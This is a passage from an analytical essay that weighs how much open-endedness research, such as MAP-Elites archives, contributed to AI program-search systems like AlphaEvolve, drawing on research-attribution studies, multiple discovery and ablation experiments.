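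The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES, which the Illinois Institute of Technology published in 1968. Its teams chose five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. They traced their history as far back as the 1850s. About 70% of the events they found were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. Another 20% were research aimed at an application, and 10% were development.

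The usual explanation for the disagreement is the length of the look-back period. Hindsight looked back about 20 years, while non-mission research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. We can check how much this explains by applying a 20-year limit to TRACES, where 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened 20 years before the innovation. Out of every 100 events, the limit would keep 21 of the 70 non-mission events and about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones. If it also kept all 10 development events, non-mission research would make up 21 of the remaining 43, or just under half.

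The shorter period cuts the share from 70% to about 50%, which is a big drop but still far above 0.3%. The choice of cases explains much of the remaining gap. Hindsight studied upgrades, such as the step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II. Its comparison excluded everything the two missiles had in common, including the Newtonian mechanics and Maxwell's equations that both depended on. TRACES studied new kinds of products, such as the first video recorder, so it had no earlier version to subtract.

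The two studies also sorted events differently. TRACES classified research by the scientist's motive and let each team decide how to apply the categories. Hindsight called basic research "undirected" only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. A physicist's work on a fundamental question inside a defence programme could therefore count as non-mission in TRACES and directed in Hindsight. Hindsight also gave the transistor the same weight as a small improvement to a fuse, although its final report singles out transistor technology as one of four groups of scientific events on which many systems relied.

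A longer look-back might not have changed Hindsight's result much. Its data contain fewer events the further back one goes, and the decline starts well before the 1945 limit is reached, which suggests that mature weapons draw mostly on recent engineering. But lost files and faded memories could also explain the pattern. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself warned that the study "did not examine the role of basic science", and Sherwin and Isenson said that their results cast no doubt on the value of basic science over 50 years or more.

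The National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense each got a result that suited its budget. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. The accusation is one-sided, since the Department of Defense had an interest too. Its report found that the department had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, although it had supplied only about $10 billion of the $16 billion the country spent on such research. The report used this finding to argue for continued funding.

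Later studies have repeated the split. The Harvard Gazette's *Most transformative meds originate in curiosity-driven science, evidence says* (2018) reports a study that started with the most important medicines and found their origins in fundamental research. SSTI, an American innovation policy organization, describes Project Retrosight, which started instead with 29 research projects on heart disease and stroke. Over 15 to 20 years, clinical research did more for society, while basic research did more for other academics. Tracing back from a success finds the basic research that contributed to it but leaves out basic research that led to no such success.

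Neither Hindsight nor TRACES examined what would have happened without the research it traced. In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still listed how to construct credible counterfactuals for research funding among its foundational open questions.

A study of AlphaEvolve would involve the same choices. A study of what separates it from FunSearch would use Hindsight's design. It would leave out the database of varied programs because both systems keep one, and Novikov and colleagues also omit it from their list of differences. A study of how a program like FunSearch became possible at all would follow TRACES and would find decades of work on evolutionary search.

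### AlphaEvolve's rival ancestors

The AlphaEvolve white paper has 119 references, including one duplicate. It cites *Evolution through Large Models* twice, once for its simulated robots and once, oddly, as work on training language models. Novelty search and POET do not appear. MAP-Elites appears once, in the sentence on the database.

How much of the list belongs to open-endedness research depends on where we draw the field's boundary.

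| What counts as the field | Works | Share of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites and *Evolution through Large Models* | 2 | 2% |
| The above, plus other work that the white paper discusses as combining language models with evolution | 20 | 17% |
| The above, plus genetic programming and island models | 29 | 25% |

The narrow boundary is the fairest for a claim about open-endedness research. The middle boundary includes FunSearch and its offshoots, which mostly came from DeepMind and its collaborators. The widest boundary credits the field with work that predates it, such as island models, for which the white paper cites a 1989 thesis.

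However, 2% is a poor measure of importance. MAP-Elites is mentioned only once, but it is one of the few cited works that the system uses, and it forms a central part of it. Dozens of other references only supply records for AlphaEvolve to beat. By contrast, Novikov and colleagues list *Evolution through Large Models* as one of several "other efforts" in the same category. They say that AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch and the tradition of genetic programming.

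Several lines of research could claim some part of the design:

- Genetic programming had long kept a pool of programs, tested them, and made new ones from the best.
- Island models protected variety within the pool, as MAP-Elites also does.
- Superoptimization, which dates from the 1980s, searched automatically for faster versions of a given program. The white paper uses this very term for AlphaEvolve.
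- Repeated sampling is the best-of-N approach, which DeepMind's AlphaCode applied to programs in 2022.
- Self-refinement shows a model its earlier attempt and what went wrong with it, then asks for a better one. Reflexion and Self-Refine both did this in 2023.

Repeated sampling and self-refinement are easy to miss in the reference list. The white paper names repeated sampling as a comparison but doesn't cite a source for it. It cites AlphaCode as an example of success in programming contests and Reflexion as an example of an agent. An automatic citation count would include both papers but wouldn't show that they represent competing lines of research that the white paper's work may have grown out of.

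Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, set out these rival lines clearly, but they make a stronger claim for the archive line than DeepMind does. They write that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve "build on evolution through large models" and on archives of diverse solutions, while DeepMind's white paper lists evolution through large models only as a similar effort. Later authors who rely on Xu and colleagues will repeat the stronger claim. Company histories also make the lines harder to separate. Sakana AI includes ALE-Agent in its own lineage, but ALE-Agent won a programming contest by drawing lessons from its failed attempts, which sounds at least as much like self-refinement as like evolution.

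The author lists connect AlphaEvolve more closely to earlier work at DeepMind than to open-endedness research. Of the 18 people who wrote the AlphaEvolve paper, six had also written the FunSearch paper. Four had worked on AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that searched for faster matrix multiplication with reinforcement learning and no evolution. None had written the MAP-Elites paper or *Evolution through Large Models*. So a DeepMind team was already looking for new algorithms by other means before it took up evolution. The team would probably have built some program-search system without open-endedness research, though perhaps with a worse database.

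### What the reference lists leave out

Authors cite work for many reasons besides having drawn on it. They cite likely reviewers, friends and famous names, and sometimes editors press them to add references. In *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (Wilhite and Fong, 2012), about one in five researchers surveyed reported that a journal had pressed them to cite its own articles. Authors also copy references from other papers. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) traced misprints from one reference list to the next and estimated that only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. Courtesy and copying inflate the credit given to works that are already well known, such as MAP-Elites, the standard reference for archives of varied solutions.

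Other omissions hide real influence. An idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". An engineer may keep varied solutions because tutorials recommend it, without having heard of Mouret or Clune. The white paper doesn't mention novelty search, but that is only weak evidence that novelty search had no influence, especially since MAP-Elites grew out of that work.

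The largest gap in citation analysis is unpublished work. If a company uses an archive search to produce training data and never says so, the link won't appear in any citation. Hindsight's organizers faced a similar problem, because they expected companies to withhold proprietary information from outside contractors. They relied mainly on government staff, since firms were more open with them. Those staff could search files and interview the inventors, and they found that ideas moved into weapons largely through personal contact. Nobody has done a comparable study inside the leading AI companies.

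### Independent discovery

Even if a complete citation record showed that AlphaEvolve's database came directly from MAP-Elites, we still wouldn't know how long DeepMind would have taken to build something equally good without MAP-Elites.

Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scientific discoveries are normally made independently by several people. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 of these discoveries, which he called multiples. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17 and nine in two. He thought that many apparent exceptions would have become multiples too, but that scientists usually drop their work when they learn that a rival has published. He argued that even geniuses fit the pattern. Other scientists independently made 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries, though it took about 30 of them to do so.

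If Merton is right, most individual discoveries have little counterfactual impact. But a list of multiples can't establish that discoveries are inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that luck alone produces much the same pattern. Imagine many people reaching blindly into an apple tree. Some apples attract two or three hands, and others attract none. If each idea within reach has $\lambda$ discoverers on average, the share with exactly $k$ discoverers is

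$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

In this model, the ratio of triplets to doublets is $\lambda/3$. Merton's list has 51 triplets and 179 doublets, so $\lambda$ is about 0.85. That would mean about 43% of the ideas within reach went undiscovered, and more than 60% of the rest were each found by only one person. The fit is rough, since Merton's list has more large multiples than the model predicts. Still, the doublets and triplets that look like evidence that discoveries are inevitable are compatible with people missing many ideas.

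Independent discovery is more likely when many people are working on a topic. The newsletter essay *Making Our Own Luck* describes a study of 21 scientific breakthroughs. In the years before each one, a burst of papers appeared on a new and fast-changing topic. If that is typical, a breakthrough usually comes when many people are close to it. But the researchers started from discoveries that had won major prizes, so the study doesn't show how often such a burst produces no breakthrough.

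Two of AlphaEvolve's own results were also found independently. It found a way to multiply a $4\times5$ matrix by a $5\times6$ matrix with 90 multiplications, down from the previous record of 93, but Novikov and colleagues note that other researchers also found one with 90 at about the same time. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but the standard design software found the same improvement at a later stage. AlphaEvolve did produce both results, as its developers report, but they would have been found without it.

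### One idea in two fields: tasks of intermediate difficulty

An agent learns little from a task it always fails or always solves. POET applied this principle by discarding obstacle courses that were too hard or too easy. The training of reasoning models now uses the same principle, so it is a good test case for whether frontier developers took an idea from open-endedness research.

In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel trained agents on randomly generated game levels. The agent constantly predicts how well it will do, and the method replays the levels on which those predictions are furthest off. A level's score is

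$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|A_t|,$$

where $A_t$ is the estimated gap between the actual and the predicted outcome at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Consider the simplest case, in which the only reward is 1 for success at the end and the agent correctly predicts its success rate $p$ throughout. It succeeds with probability $p$ and is then off by $1-p$. It fails with probability $1-p$ and is then off by $p$. The expected score is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

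Real agents predict badly, so the score doesn't behave this well in practice. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the scores used by leading methods of this type tracked how often the agent succeeded, so that it spent much of its time on levels it had already mastered. They proposed measuring the success rate and choosing levels by "learnability", which is simply

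$$p(1-p).$$

Language-model researchers reached a very similar rule from another direction. DAPO, a training method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, has the model answer each problem $G$ times and scores each answer against the average for that problem. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing. DAPO's "dynamic sampling" discards such problems and draws new ones until the batch is full. A problem survives with probability

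$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With $G=2$, this equals $2p(1-p)$, twice the learnability. DAPO used 16 answers, which makes the curve much flatter, so nearly all problems are kept except those where $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used another rule for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it described in January 2025. It tracked the success rate $p$ on each problem and sampled problems in proportion to $1-p$.

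| Success rate | Learnability | Chance that DAPO keeps the problem | Kimi's sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 81% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 81% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Kimi's rule is a weaker match than people sometimes suggest. It gives more weight to harder problems, and the most to those the model never solves, which DAPO would discard. However, the developers moved from easier to harder problems during training, which brings the overall effect closer to that of the other methods.

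Neither the DAPO paper nor the Kimi report appears to cite *Prioritized Level Replay* or *No Regrets*. DAPO's designers didn't need them, because the rule follows from the arithmetic of their own training algorithm. A third group, which published a method called PRIME in early 2025, kept only problems the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

There is a documented route for the $p(1-p)$ rule from open-endedness research to language models. In February 2025, a month before DAPO, Foster and Foerster applied the rule to language models in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*. Foerster had co-written *No Regrets*, so he carried the idea over himself. But PRIME and DAPO appeared within weeks of that paper, so companies would probably train reasoning models in much the same way if it had never been written.

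The idea is older than all of these papers. Florensa, Held and colleagues trained simulated robots on "goals of intermediate difficulty" in 2017, before POET. The formula also appeared earlier, in educational testing. In a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the information a test question gives about a student's ability is $p(1-p)$, and computerized tests use this kind of calculation to choose the next question.

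Uncited influence remains possible. DAPO's designers may have absorbed the principle from general discussion of curricula, some of which came from open-endedness researchers. The three language-model groups also weren't fully independent, since all were responding to the reasoning models OpenAI had released the previous autumn. But those models also made it more likely that someone would have found the idea anyway, because they led many people to work on the same problem at once.

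Dynamic sampling clearly helped. When DAPO added it as the last of its changes, the model's score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 42 to 50. But the field probably brought that gain forward by a few weeks at most. If training efficiency triples every year, a month's delay to all progress would lower efficiency by a factor of $3^{1/12}$, or about 1.1, and a delay to this one technique would have held up only part of that progress.

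### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

This history gives some support to Clune's claim that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does. Several groups arrived at the rule for choosing tasks, and DeepMind had other ways to search for algorithms. The idea of keeping a population of programs diverse also had more than one source. FunSearch divided its programs among islands and, within each island, grouped them by their pattern of scores on different tests. This has much the same effect as a MAP-Elites grid, though the method is different.

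These examples show that one researcher's absence would change little, but not that the outcome is inevitable, because in each case other people were free to continue the work and had the computers to do so. Merton's multiple discoveries have the same limitation. If a government or an agreement among developers stopped all the groups at once, nobody would be left to make the discovery independently.

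A person or laboratory can also be easier to replace than a whole field. Suppose an open-endedness laboratory had an idea that another laboratory in the field would have had a month later, but that researchers outside the field would have needed two years to reach. Every member of the field can truthfully say that somebody else would have done the work, yet the field as a whole still brought the idea forward by two years. Clune's argument therefore applies much better to his own decision than to the existence of open-endedness research.

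The claim that the ideas would have been found anyway also fits 2026 better than 2019. In 2019, Clune's *AI-GAs* described the generation of learning environments as the least studied part of his programme. An idea that few people are working on is less likely to be found independently, so early work on it deserves more of the credit, and more of the blame if the results are harmful. One more researcher matters less now that several well-funded companies are pursuing self-improvement. Supporters who call the field both neglected and inevitable should specify which years each description applies to.

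If self-improving AI would have arrived without any open-endedness research, the field, like Clune himself, is responsible only for bringing the benefits and dangers sooner.

The same discount applies to the field's safety tools, because others might have built them too. Nobody has estimated how much later those tools, or the corresponding capabilities, would have arrived without the field. Clune's argument holds only if the safety tools would have been harder to replace than the capabilities.

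## What removing a component from a system shows

AlphaEvolve might have had a simpler database if DeepMind had not known about MAP-Elites. Researchers can estimate how much that would have mattered by replacing an archive with something simpler and running the search again. Supporters of open-endedness research expect the search to perform clearly worse without the archive, especially on problems that need a long series of improvements. Groups that build archive-based systems have mostly found that it does. But when two later studies gave archive-based systems and much simpler methods the same budget, the simpler methods did about as well or better.

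### Results in favour of the archive

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on faster matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. For matrix multiplication, they made five reduced versions. One removed evolution by returning to the same initial program every time. The other four used only a small language model, left background material out of the prompt, let the search change only one function, or stopped the model from rewriting its own instructions. Averaged over three runs, every reduced version did worse than the full system.

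None of these versions isolates the effect of the archive. Novikov and colleagues did not report a version that kept only the best program, or one that kept a plain list of the top ten. Either might have done as well as the database inspired by MAP-Elites.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-wrote, reports a more informative test. Its self-rewriting coding agent is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests each change instead. Only the agent's tools and working methods change, while the language model inside it stays the same throughout.

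1. The system draws a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

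An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

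After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions.

| Version | Which agent is modified next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
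| Greedy | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification | Any in the archive, but the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest that still works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminates 27 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, but the version without an archive is a weak baseline. It continues from its latest agent even when an earlier one was better, and few engineers would work that way. The greedy version, which always builds on its best agent, still gains nearly 20 points. That leaves about 10 points attributable to the freedom to build on other agents.

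The winning agent's ancestry directly supports the stepping-stone argument. Two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent. A greedy search would have abandoned both lines. Some of each drop may be measurement noise, because the system tested most agents on at most 60 tasks.

Noise affects the whole comparison. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Those runs were fairly consistent, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the Polyglot scores in the table come from just 50 tasks, so the full system's lead over the greedy version is only four tasks. The system also used those tasks to choose its winning agent, which favours agents that got lucky. The winner solved 38% of those tasks but only 30.7% of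 the complete benchmark. The greedy version's score would probably fall on the complete benchmark too, but nobody has reported by how much.

The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. It ended up performing as well as a good open-source agent designed by hand, but worse than the best proprietary ones. So even if the archive accounts for 10 points in this system, human engineers had already reached the same performance without it.

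*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested MAP-Elites itself. CodeEvolve is an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve in which every island has its own MAP-Elites archive. The task was to pack 32 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. The paper compared the usual MAP-Elites grid, a variant with irregularly shaped cells, and a plain pool of limited size, which a new program could enter only by beating the worst member. The search beat AlphaEvolve's published result only with MAP-Elites, and the irregular cells did best.

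CodeEvolve's best packing scores 2.93957 and AlphaEvolve's scores 2.93794, a difference of only 0.06%. Assumpção and colleagues plot their results on a logarithmic scale that magnifies differences near the top. A difference this small may matter to a mathematician looking for a record, but it is weak evidence that the archive contributes much to the system's performance.

Several other parts of CodeEvolve were just as "necessary" for beating AlphaEvolve on this problem. The search also failed to beat it when programs could not migrate between islands, when they could migrate between all islands at once, and when the prompt showed the parent's ancestors but no other programs. Crediting each part with the whole 0.06% margin would count that margin several times. Assumpção and colleagues attribute the results to how the parts interact.

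Their comparison with other systems makes the archive look less important still. They ran CodeEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, three times each on the same circle problem, with the same model and matched budgets. CodeEvolve averaged 2.938, ShinkaEvolve 2.532 and OpenEvolve 2.849. All three systems keep archives, so these much larger differences must come mainly from how the systems use their archives or from something else.

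The fairest of the developers' own tests is in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), the paper that introduced Sakana AI's system. When choosing which program to modify, the system usually favours good programs but can pick weaker ones. The paper compares this method with random search and with hill climbing, which always modifies the best program so far, on a circle-packing problem. Hill climbing did well at first and then levelled off, while the usual method kept improving and finished ahead. Rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones also helped a great deal. These results match what the stepping-stone argument predicts, though they again come from a single problem.

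### Simple sampling against ShinkaEvolve

All these experiments weaken a finished system. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) instead built two very simple methods from scratch and compared them with Sakana's ShinkaEvolve. They had little reason to want ShinkaEvolve to lose, since Risi works at Sakana and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there.

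The independent sampling method is plain best-of-N with about 2,000 programs. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs, then writes 20 more after seeing three from the previous round with their scores. The method picks those three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

They compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling and sequential sampling on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using the same family of models and $20 per problem for each method. All three methods found the same answer on two problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling by five to two and lost to sequential sampling by four to three. This is a poor result for a system with dozens of settings, but it does not show that sampling without any feedback is just as good.

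On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. At this budget, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. All three fell far short of the record, so comparing their scores is little help in predicting which method would reach it with a larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues think their results would hold at larger budgets, and cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple search rivalled AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

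The two simple methods, independent and sequential sampling, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a search designed for machine learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling matched it on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both methods repair their code using error messages. The competition results clearly depended on feedback but not on an archive.

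#### Changing the problem

Changing the problem given to the search helped most. One of the nine problems asks for a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. Earlier mathematicians had built the function from four polynomials and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept that set-up and reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in the new comparison. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was about twenty times as large as the one from searching within the old set-up.

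Human experts made that change. Present systems search for answers to a problem that somebody else has set, and they don't change the problem's definition, the background knowledge or the test. Gideoni and colleagues call this "confined" open-endedness. They conclude that code evolution is not open-ended enough, and would like systems that can change those parts too.

If reformulating problems produces the largest gains, and people still do it, those gains can't be attributed to the archives in today's systems. Although this weakens the claim that supporters of open-endedness research make about existing systems, it strengthens their claim about future ones, because it fits their view that the largest discoveries come from new questions.

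### Why an archive makes each program dearer

Two searches that test the same number of programs may spend very different amounts writing and testing them. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each search the same budget of 600,000 tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words) per problem, worth about four dollars. The budget covered all the text that the model read or wrote, including its private reasoning and any calls that produced no program.

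An archive search uses up this budget quickly because the model has to reread archived programs each time it writes a new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem description and each program are 2,000 tokens long. In best-of-N, the model reads the description and writes a program, which uses 4,000 tokens. In refinement, it also reads the program it is improving, which brings the total to 6,000. In an archive search where the model also reads a parent and two other programs for inspiration, the total is 10,000. A budget of 600,000 tokens is then enough for 150, 100 or 60 programs, respectively.

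The real differences were larger. Xu and colleagues ran the searches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems with no known perfect solution. They used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve. Independent refinement, the simplest of their refinement methods, writes a program, improves it over a few turns using test results, and then starts again from the problem description.

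| Search | Programs tested per problem | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 6,250 | 1426 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1560 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,200 | 1402 |

Independent refinement scored 158 points above the ShinkaEvolve port and 133 above best-of-N. In a separate set of runs, it beat a port of OpenEvolve by 207 points. In the ShinkaEvolve port, programs shown for inspiration filled 46% of a typical prompt, and a fifth of the requests for a changed program produced nothing to test.

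We can add these prices to the earlier calculation, in which saving progress cuts the attempts needed for $m$ successive improvements from $1/p^m$ to about $m/p$. If each attempt by the search that saves its progress costs $c$ times as much, that search is cheaper overall only when

$$c<\frac{1}{m\,p^{\,m-1}}.$$

For three improvements and a strong model with $p=1/2$, the limit is 1.3. The port's programs cost about 3.6 times as much as those of best-of-N, so best-of-N would do better. The limit rises to 5.3 with six improvements, and it is 33 with three improvements and $p=1/10$. An archive search could therefore do worse than best-of-N on easy problems and much better on hard ones.

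Refinement also saves progress, at half the port's cost per program. On these problems, the benefits of the archive's variety did not justify the extra cost. Cost doesn't fully explain the port's lower score, though. With twice the budget, the port tested 47 programs per problem, more than the 39 tested by FlashEvolve, a refinement method that Xu and colleagues designed, but it still scored 108 points lower.

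FlashEvolve adds several rules to independent refinement, such as starting new attempts from the best program so far, but reports that none of them produced a reliable gain. On this benchmark, a few turns of improvement followed by a fresh start worked as well as anything more elaborate. Fresh starts also produce variety, so the result is compatible with variety being important, but it suggests that a search can get enough variety without an archive.

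Equal token budgets can mean unequal spending, because developers usually pay less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and an archive search reads a great deal. On a ten-problem subset, in different sets of runs, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 for best-of-N and $3.56 for the port. With equal spending, the port might well overtake best-of-N, which led it by only 24 points. The port would probably still lose to refinement, since doubling its budget was not enough to catch FlashEvolve.

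How much of the prompt an archive takes up also depends on the design. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a search with islands and MAP-Elites grids in which the model normally sees only an identifier, the scores and a short description for each program, and can retrieve the full code when needed. If this works well, an archive could offer variety without filling half of every prompt.

### Why the studies disagree

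Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers put in the archive's place. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) splits OpenEvolve into parts that other researchers often treat as one. OpenEvolve keeps a list of its best programs, sometimes picks a parent at random, shows the model extra programs from a MAP-Elites grid, and runs several islands side by side. Researchers can remove all of these or only one, and call either "removing the archive".

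| What the comparison method builds on | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The initial program only | Novikov and colleagues | Archive clearly better |
| The latest agent | Zhang and colleagues | 50% with the archive, 23% without |
| The best agent or program so far | Zhang and colleagues; *ShinkaEvolve* | 50% against 39.7%; archive better on one packing problem |
| A plain pool of good programs | Assumpção and colleagues | Archive better by a tiny margin on one problem |
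| Three random programs from the last round | Gideoni and colleagues | Simple method equal or better on 6 of 9 problems |
| The program from the current short attempt | Xu and colleagues | Simple method better by 158 points |

The archive's advantage is largest over methods that discard their progress, and it shrinks or disappears against methods that keep some useful information. Saving progress is an old and obvious idea that could have come from many fields. Only the deliberate preservation of variety is distinctive to open-endedness research, and the evidence that it helps is much more mixed.

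Prompts also account for some of the disagreement. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles contains the best known score and hints about which arrangements to try. The system found its published solution in three runs out of three with this prompt, but in only one out of three when Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with a plain description of the task. Comparing ShinkaEvolve with a rival that lacks the hints may therefore credit the search with knowledge that a person supplied. Giving every method the same prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the hints made both simple methods worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's typical mistakes.

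Stronger models may need archives less, because they find each improvement more easily. CodeEvolve tested MAP-Elites with a fairly small open model, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their simple methods. Xu and colleagues also tried two other models, comparing five searches on each but leaving out the port. The five searches scored within 175 points of one another with GPT-5.2 and within 42 with Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of search can matter a good deal with one model and hardly at all with another. Nobody has properly tested this explanation by varying the strength of the model while comparing an archive with hill climbing across many problems.

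Few of the studies had enough runs to settle small differences. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve once per problem because the experiments were expensive. Xu and colleagues ran each search three times on 40 problems, enough to detect differences of about 61 points. Their lead over the port of ShinkaEvolve is well above that, and they recorded their predictions in advance. But they made the port themselves, and it used one language model instead of several. It also had to write its first program within the budget, whereas ShinkaEvolve's published results on ALE-Bench began from programs that another agent had written.

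When a search picks its winner by a noisy test, the winner may also owe part of its score to luck. Gideoni and colleagues used three systems to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, and chose the best by its score on 30 questions asked three times each. The winning procedures scored more than ten percentage points lower on the following year's questions, while a simple majority vote, which no search had selected, dropped only about five. A longer search is more likely to find a lucky candidate because it tests more of them, so a system can appear to keep improving after real progress has stopped.

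All of these budgets are far below what a determined company could spend. Experiments at four or twenty dollars per problem show that archives are a bad default for cheap searches. AlphaEvolve's budget is undisclosed, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was much larger. The case for archives is strongest for long chains of difficult improvements, where controlled comparisons provide the least evidence. On present evidence, the prediction that open-ended search needs its archive is wrong as a general rule but could still hold for the hardest problems.

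### From research prototypes to production systems

Even a perfect ablation of ShinkaEvolve would not show how much open-endedness research contributed to a production system. One obstacle to measuring that directly is cost. Gideoni and colleagues spent more than $70 in total to repeat an experiment on one mathematical problem with three methods. Training a frontier model again without one component would cost far more and give the developer a worse model. Developers therefore have reason to test components on small models, but those tests are a poor guide to any gain that changes with scale.

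Another obstacle is that components depend on each other, as Gundlach and colleagues found in the transformer. CodeEvolve shows the same kind of dependence in a search system. A production system has far more parts, and its engineers have tuned them to work together.

Engineers who lost a component would also readjust the rest of the system, and the comparisons above show how much that can matter. At its default settings, ShinkaEvolve was not competitive with the simple methods, so Gideoni and colleagues adjusted it. Among other changes, they limited the model's private reasoning, used five islands instead of two, and showed the model two archived programs instead of four. An ablation without such readjustment measures how much a particular system relies on a component, not how good the system would be after engineers spent months adapting it to work without that component.

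Removing a component also leaves in place whatever it has already produced. If Google deleted AlphaEvolve, its data centres would still use the rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines, so an ablation would show no dependence on AlphaEvolve.

### A training recipe improved one change at a time

Recording each improvement as engineers add it provides a different kind of evidence. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest in training a small language model, is a rare public example. Contestants try to reach a fixed level of text prediction as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips, and anyone who beats the record publishes the new code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

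Sorting these records by where their main idea came from gives a rough division of credit. Ideas imported from papers and software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the imported ideas account for more than half of the gain. The sorting takes some judgement. For example, one record gained 30% mainly by adopting a newly released library, so most of the credit belongs to people who never entered the contest.

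The speedrun resembles hill climbing, since each record has to beat the one before it. It kept improving for nearly two years without a formal archive of slower but interesting programs. A supporter of open-endedness could reply that the contestants had a far better archive in the field's published research, and that most of the speedup came from drawing on it. That is a fair argument for the value of varied ideas, but it isn't evidence for MAP-Elites in particular, because scientists were publishing papers long before anyone designed a quality-diversity algorithm.

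Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human partner. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. The public history doesn't show how much computing power the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed them, so we can't use these records to compare different kinds of search.

As a measure of credit, the speedrun has the opposite bias to an ablation of the finished program. It measures each change by the gain it brought to the recipe at the time, so an early trick keeps its recorded gain even if a later one has replaced it. Contestants have not removed the 77 changes one by one from the current version. The speedrun shows only one order of adding them, so nobody can calculate Shapley values from it. It also has no record of failed ideas.

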